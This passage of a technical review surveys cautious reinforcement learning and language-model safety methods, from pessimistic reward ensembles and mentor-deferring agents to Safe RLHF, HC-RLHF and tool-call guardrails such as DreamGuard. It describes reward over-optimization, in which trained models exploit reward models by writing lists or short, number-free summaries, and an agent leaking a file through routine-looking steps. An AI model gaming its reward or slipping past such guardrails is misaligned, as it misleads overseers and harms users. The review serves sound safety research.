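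Mohammedalamen and colleagues then added a help action that earns 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and loses 1.22 when it isn't. On new images, the cautious policies used this action when help was available and switched to low digits when it wasn't. But they were less accurate on familiar images. With a new policy for each image, the 1-of-20 agent named 84% of familiar digits correctly when help was available and 89% when it wasn't, while the averaging agent named 99% correctly in both cases.

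Caution also depends on having enough training data. With 1% of the digits and some noise in the rewards, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often on new images. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a constant reward, so their estimate of that reward was uncertain too. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. This is a weakness, since an agent with very little experience arguably needs caution most.

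### Obstacles on the road

The last task requires planning. The agent drives a car along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, at a speed from 0 to 3. It can see two spaces ahead, so at full speed it moves farther per step than it can see. It can accelerate, brake, cruise or change lanes, and a change of speed affects only later steps. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in a ditch, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also appear on the road in the test.

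With N = 20, policies with a lower k drove more slowly. They hit obstacles less often, and at lower speeds. The averaging policy almost always drove at full speed, as it had learned to do on the empty road.

Suppose five of the 20 networks extend the collision penalty from the ditch to the road, and the other 15 don't. Driving over an obstacle at full speed earns 3 for the distance, and those five networks predict a penalty of 6. The average prediction is 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so the averaging agent keeps going. With k = 5, the prediction is −3, which makes braking or changing lanes worthwhile.

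The agent became cautious about road obstacles before it had hit one, but it already had some information about harm, because it had learned from the reward that collisions in the ditch are bad. If the familiar world had contained no collisions, the networks might still have disagreed about obstacles, but none of them would have learned to predict a large loss.

The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about reward. Snow is dangerous largely because it changes how a car brakes and steers, so the method doesn't yet cover the motivating example of driving in snow. It stores a separate policy entry for every state and has to evaluate each policy exactly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

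### The worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, include uncertainty about how the world works. Their agent is an idealized Bayesian learner with a countable set of world models. Each model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest:

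policy = argmax over π of [min over the kept models ν of V_ν(π)]

V_ν(π) is the discounted reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues' harm bound also uses the worst plausible theory, but it requires each theory to include a probability of harm.

Suppose the delivery robot has three models with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The loading bay has a value of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 under these models, and the quiet corridor has a value of 0.6 under all three. With β = 0.95, the robot keeps the first two models. The bay's worst value is then 0.7, so the robot goes through the bay. With β = 0.98, it also keeps the third model, so the bay's worst value falls to 0 and the robot takes the corridor.

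Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would collect. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. With a mentor's value of 0.75, a worst-case value of 0.60 and a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers to the mentor 7.5% of the time. It always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

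Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened before and that a program of limited complexity could recognize. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The proof imagines a doom model, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until then, no observation can favour the truth over the doom model, just as the robot's records couldn't rule out a deadly loading bay. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set, and any policy that is about to cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. In terms of the doom model's prior probability w, the guarantee is:

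probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995.

The theorem applies to harmless events too. There is a doom model for the robot's first collision and one for the first time it carries flowers. If both have the same prior, the agent avoids both events until the mentor has shown that no disaster follows. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

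These guarantees assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for complex worlds, and their performance results don't show how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The results also compare the agent with a mentor starting from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent can pass such a comparison after ruining everything, because the mentor could do no better from there. This objection applies to the performance results, while the safety theorem separately limits how the agent could get into such a state.

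### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut and colleagues use an example to show why an agent without prior knowledge needs help. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot work out which is which from anything it has seen.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all T steps is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

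Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. If the agent is in situation x but copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between x and x′ from what it would be if it copied the mentor's action for x. This assumption alone doesn't make it safe to ask rarely. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of situations, an answer in one group reveals nothing about the others, and L is 1. In their construction, each wrong guess then adds an average risk of 1 in 4,000. An agent that rarely asks and guesses wrong on half of a million steps would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

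They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments, it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. At other times, it draws a policy according to the weights and notes the action that policy proposes.
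3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if one number describes a situation, a million steps allow roughly 100 mistakes, each adding at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%. The bound on the total risk beyond the mentor's own falls towards zero as T grows, even though the number of mistakes may rise.

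An agent that needs less and less help over time may still need a lot of it. For situations described by n numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, that allows questions on 10% of steps for n = 1 and on 72% for n = 10. Cutting that share to a tenth takes a million times as many steps for n = 1 and 10⁴² times as many for n = 10. These are upper limits, so an agent may need far fewer questions in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that for anything as complex as a camera image.

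The similarity check also has to measure the right things. An oil patch could make one of two nearly identical positions in the loading bay much more dangerous than the other, which would require a huge L. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues found that the agent's internal representation left out the coin, so two levels that differed only in the coin's position would look the same.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also covers reward. It shows that an agent can come close to the mentor's total reward while asking questions less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. The agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, and this guarantee again weakens quickly as situations become more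 complex. According to the paper, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can go on to do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but that proof covers only a finite number of states.

In *When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), the agent learns to detect and avoid states it can't get out of by itself, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and asks for help if it enters one. The detector is already a kind of danger estimate, though. In simulated control tasks, the method needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods.

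### What a single scale leaves out

An agent that is pessimistic about reward does not represent the severity of harm separately from reward. If a plausible reward function predicts a loss of 10, a hospital robot is equally cautious whether the loss would come from delivering a meal to the wrong ward or from knocking over a patient. The problem is worse in one respect for Cohen and Hutter's agent, because a flat battery that is never recharged and a fatal accident can both mean zero reward forever. A designer can give the patient's injury a much larger penalty, but must then define that harm and choose a number for it after all.

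As with RACER, the designer can't set a limit on danger. Lowering k or raising β makes the agent more careful about everything unfamiliar, including harmless things, and neither setting corresponds to a collision rate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's theory concerns the probability of catastrophe, but it limits only how much worse the agent does than the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have the same chance.

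An action can also remain dangerous after experience has removed the uncertainty about it. If collisions don't reduce the delivery robot's reward, its reward networks will give similar estimates for the familiar route past the waiting room, and even a 1-of-20 policy will take that route despite the 9% risk.

The advantage of these methods is greatest for harms nobody anticipated. A safety critic learns only about harms that the cost signal marks, while Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers events the designer never thought of. The driving task is a weaker argument for leaving out the danger value, because the training rewards already included collisions. A designer could have recorded the same ditch collisions as costs and trained an ensemble of safety critics on them. Those critics might well have disagreed about obstacles on the road, as the reward networks did, and the designer could then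 have limited the upper estimate of danger. Mohammedalamen and colleagues didn't compare their method with such an ensemble.

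## Separate reward and harm models for language models

When a language model answers a question, its whole response can count as one action. The state is the prompt, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The episode ends after that action, so there is no later state to value and training does not need the Bellman update. The designer needs one network that scores how good a response is and another that scores how harmful it is.

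No sensor can measure whether an answer is good or harmful, so the scores usually come from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives two responses the scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the first response scores one point higher, this probability is about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

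A single ranking combines judgments of helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so each rater has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgments and treated harm as a constraint:

1. Crowdworkers label each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
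2. They rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings.
4. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
5. PPO trains the language model to maximize average reward while a Lagrange multiplier penalizes average cost above the limit.

The cost model minimizes this loss for each pair of responses:

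L = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

Here w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one. Each response's s is +1 if the crowdworkers labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The ranking term pushes the cost of w above the cost of l. The label terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. As with average costs per episode, many mild answers can offset a few terrible ones. A designer can tighten the limit by adding a constant to the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes such offsetting harder by comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model.

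Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful at the start and 2.45% after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. But each round added newly labelled data, and from the second round on, the researchers included prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. The drop in harmful responses therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the new data, and not just the effect of separating reward from harm.

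Two comparisons better isolate the effect of separating helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when giving a single overall preference, compared with 69% when judging only helpfulness and 66.53% when judging only safety. A model trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the kind of preference data used here, also found no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label, so a helpfulness model can't replace a harm model.

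Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the harm score from the reward with a fixed weight. They tested seven weights, and none did as well as the adjustable multiplier. This evidence is weakened by the lack of tests between 2 and 5 or between 5 and 10, where a weight might have worked.

Training normally builds the trade-off between reward and harm into the language model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. This should make it easier to change the tolerance for harm later.

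Safe RLHF does not measure epistemic uncertainty. A combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or harmful, but its scores come with no estimate of how reliable each one is.

### Disagreement between reward models

Research on uncertainty in RLHF has focused mainly on the reward model. Training pushes a language model toward responses with high scores, including responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the actual quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

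*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score a meaningless response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, and all five give a decent response a 2. The meaningless response has the higher mean, 3 to 2, but its lowest score is 1. Its variance is 16, so with a multiple of 0.5 the third rule gives it −5. The decent response gets 2 under every rule, so it ranks higher under the last two.

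Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the plausible rewards r, and a smaller β means more caution. For the meaningless response, the formula gives 2.35 at β = 10 and 1.22 at β = 1. It approaches the mean of 3 as β grows and the lowest score of 1 as β shrinks. The variance penalty approximates this formula by keeping only the first correction to the mean. At β = 1 it gives the −5 above, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. The penalty is the same whether a score is unusually high or unusually low by the same amount, and when the spread is large, it can put a response's value far below the worst plausible reward.

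Coste and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the training pairs and score the real quality of the results. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When the language model generated many responses and kept the one with the highest combined score, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In this setting, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

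With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a penalty weight of 0.2, and the policy then performed noticeably worse.

### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. After a language model was trained against one of them, they disagreed much more, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

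Ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. In a summarization task, the largest reward models scored many candidate summaries, and an evaluator compared the top-scoring one with the original model's output. The top-scoring summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared one pretrained model, which takes less compute but gives less variety.

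Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the language model wrote about half of its answers as lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. A language model trained against a third ensemble, which rewarded factual accuracy, learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push responses into regions far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble of cost models could fail in the same way, for example by giving low costs to harmful answers written in a form that no crowdworker had labelled.

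In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, taking the mean score usually worked as well as the cautious rules, and taking the lowest score did worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. This may partly explain Coste and colleagues' more favourable results, since most of their experiments used a reward model with just 44 million parameters.

Measuring distance from familiar data can reveal a problem even when all the ensemble members agree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) deducts reward from responses whose internal features lie far from those of responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. It gives distance more weight in directions where the earlier responses varied little. This would detect a sudden preference for lists if the features represent lists, but features can leave out what matters, as the missing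 coin in CoinRun showed.

Ensembles also take extra memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty measure that needs less of both. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal calibration instead and gives unreliable rewards less influence on training. Its tests include safety preference data, but it still measures uncertainty about the reward. None of these methods adds a margin to a separate danger estimate.

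### A safety test on held-out prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to the cost side of Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training uses a pessimistic constraint:

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

τ is the limit on cost, and K grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the amount of data. When training ends, the language model answers the test prompts, and the program calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

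upper bound = mean cost + t · (standard deviation of cost) / √m

m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 0 and the developer wants 90% confidence. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin is about 0.10, so a model passes with a mean cost of −0.20 but fails with −0.05. The constraint during training is much stricter. With batches of 128 responses and Chittepu and colleagues' settings, K is about 0.5, so the mean cost must stay below about −2.5. The extra margin offsets the optimistic bias from repeatedly adjusting a model on the same data.

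The theorem guarantees at most a 10% chance that the procedure returns a model whose average cost is above the limit. It assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that the average cost follows a bell curve, and that users send the same mix of prompts after release. Chittepu and colleagues note that another inequality can replace the bell-curve assumption if costs have known bounds. The assumption about users is harder to replace, because people who want harmful answers rephrase their requests until one works. Retraining until a model passes also weakens the guarantee, because each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

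The margin covers only the sampling error in the average learned cost. If the cost model rates a dangerous kind of answer as harmless, adding test prompts tightens the bound around the wrong average. The calculation does not include epistemic uncertainty about the harm of a particular response.

Chittepu and colleagues' cost model also lacks a fixed zero point, because they train it on rankings alone, without the label terms in Dai and colleagues' loss. Rankings determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a reward model fits such data equally well if it adds any constant to all its scores for a prompt, and the same holds for costs. The training data therefore do not tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and harmful, so an average cost below zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

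Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. GPT-4o mini judged pairs of responses, and the table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for HC-RLHF:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall, on prompts from eight safety categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 | 28 / 55 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 | 35 / 45 / 20 |

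The helpfulness and harmlessness columns are based on 100 prompts each. Chance could explain the lead in harmlessness, but not the lead in helpfulness.

They tested the guarantee on a third model, Qwen2-1.5B. In 30 runs with 1,000 training prompts, every model passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a larger set. This is consistent with the promised 10%, but the test never rejected a model, so the runs don't show that it catches unsafe ones. On the Llama model, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed only −9 and −12.

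### Judging a tool call before it runs

A language-model agent also acts through tools, for example by running a command or sending an email. Harm can come several steps after the action that made it possible. An agent might leak an internal file through a series of steps that each look routine, such as finding the file, moving it to a shared folder and later creating a public link.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a guardrail for such sequences. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the task so far. For each proposed tool call, it predicts the summary after the call and outputs two danger scores, one for immediate harm and one for harm that is building up. The training target for the second score is 1 for a hazardous action, and for an action k steps before the first hazard it is:

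target = exp(−(k − 1)/ρ)

With ρ = 4, an action five steps before the hazard gets a target of 0.37. The target is zero beyond a fixed horizon. As in intrinsic fear, steps before the hazard also get positive labels, but here the labels decrease with distance from it.

The guardrail then decides as follows:

1. It averages the build-up scores over time in two ways, one that retains older evidence and one that covers only recent steps.
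2. It combines these averages with the immediate score so that any one high value raises the total. If the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with equal full weight, the total is 1 − 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.66.
3. It blocks the call if the immediate score exceeds one threshold, holds it for a cautious intervention if the total exceeds another, and otherwise lets it run.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on the scores of safe runs. This controls how often the guardrail interrupts harmless work, but not how many hazards it misses.

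DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, but a guardrail that stopped everything would score 100% on that measure. The test with a working agent is more informative because it also measures task utility. In that test, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of task utility, the best balance among the guardrails compared. It took 25 milliseconds per call on average, whereas guardrails that consult a large language model often need several seconds.

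Other systems add an explicit confidence estimate. *AgentTrust* (2026) returns one of five risk levels for each tool call, a separate confidence between 0 and 1, and a verdict that can send the call to a person. A designer can then treat a confident "medium" rating differently from an uncertain one. *ReDAct* (2026) estimates only how uncertain a small model is about its next action, and passes uncertain decisions to a larger model. It doesn't estimate harm, so the small model would run a destructive command if its uncertainty was low.

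An agent can also look for a safer action. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent whose tool call triggers the guardrail either refuses or proposes a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. *LCO* (2026) asks a language model to pick the safest and most effective of several candidate actions, or none if all are clearly unsafe. The model weighs benefit against harm but does not score them separately, so a designer has no danger score to limit.

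Declining to act is hard for current agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks where the right decision may be to make no tool call. In one example, the request is to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, and a careful agent checks that a seat is free before cancelling. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining when they should.

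Making no tool call isn't always safe either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave seven models nearly 300 harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. Mistral-7B declined to use the tool 273 times, but in 64.5% of those cases it answered from its training instead. Counting these answers raised its harm rate from 7.8% to 67.2%. Across the seven models, such answers raised the harm rate by an average of 11.2 percentage points. A guardrail that checks only tool calls would miss all of these answers, so the text response needs a separate danger estimate.

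### Which systems estimate all three

The table compares what the systems estimate for a response or tool call. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a guardrail for agents that write research reports. The guardrail rates each web source on three scales from 1 to 5, flags malicious ones, and asks the user when its confidence is low.

| System | Reward | Harm | Uncertainty |
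|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward-model ensembles | Yes | No | About reward |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Only sampling error in average cost |
| DreamGuard | No | Yes | No separate estimate |
| AgentTrust | No | Yes | Confidence score |
| ReDAct | No | No | About the next action |
| Research-report guardrail | Quality ratings | Malicious or not | Confidence score |

No system in the table estimates the reward and danger of each action, along with the epistemic uncertainty in both. The research-report guardrail comes closest for a single decision, but its ratings describe the quality of a source, not the reward from using it, and a model's stated confidence does not necessarily fall where it has little data. HC-RLHF estimates reward, danger and uncertainty only for the language model as a whole.

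The documented precedent among released models is Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, which Chittepu and colleagues list among earlier work with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Those two models cover the reward and danger estimates, but not uncertainty. Other deployed models may also estimate uncertainty, since developers don't publish everything about their training.
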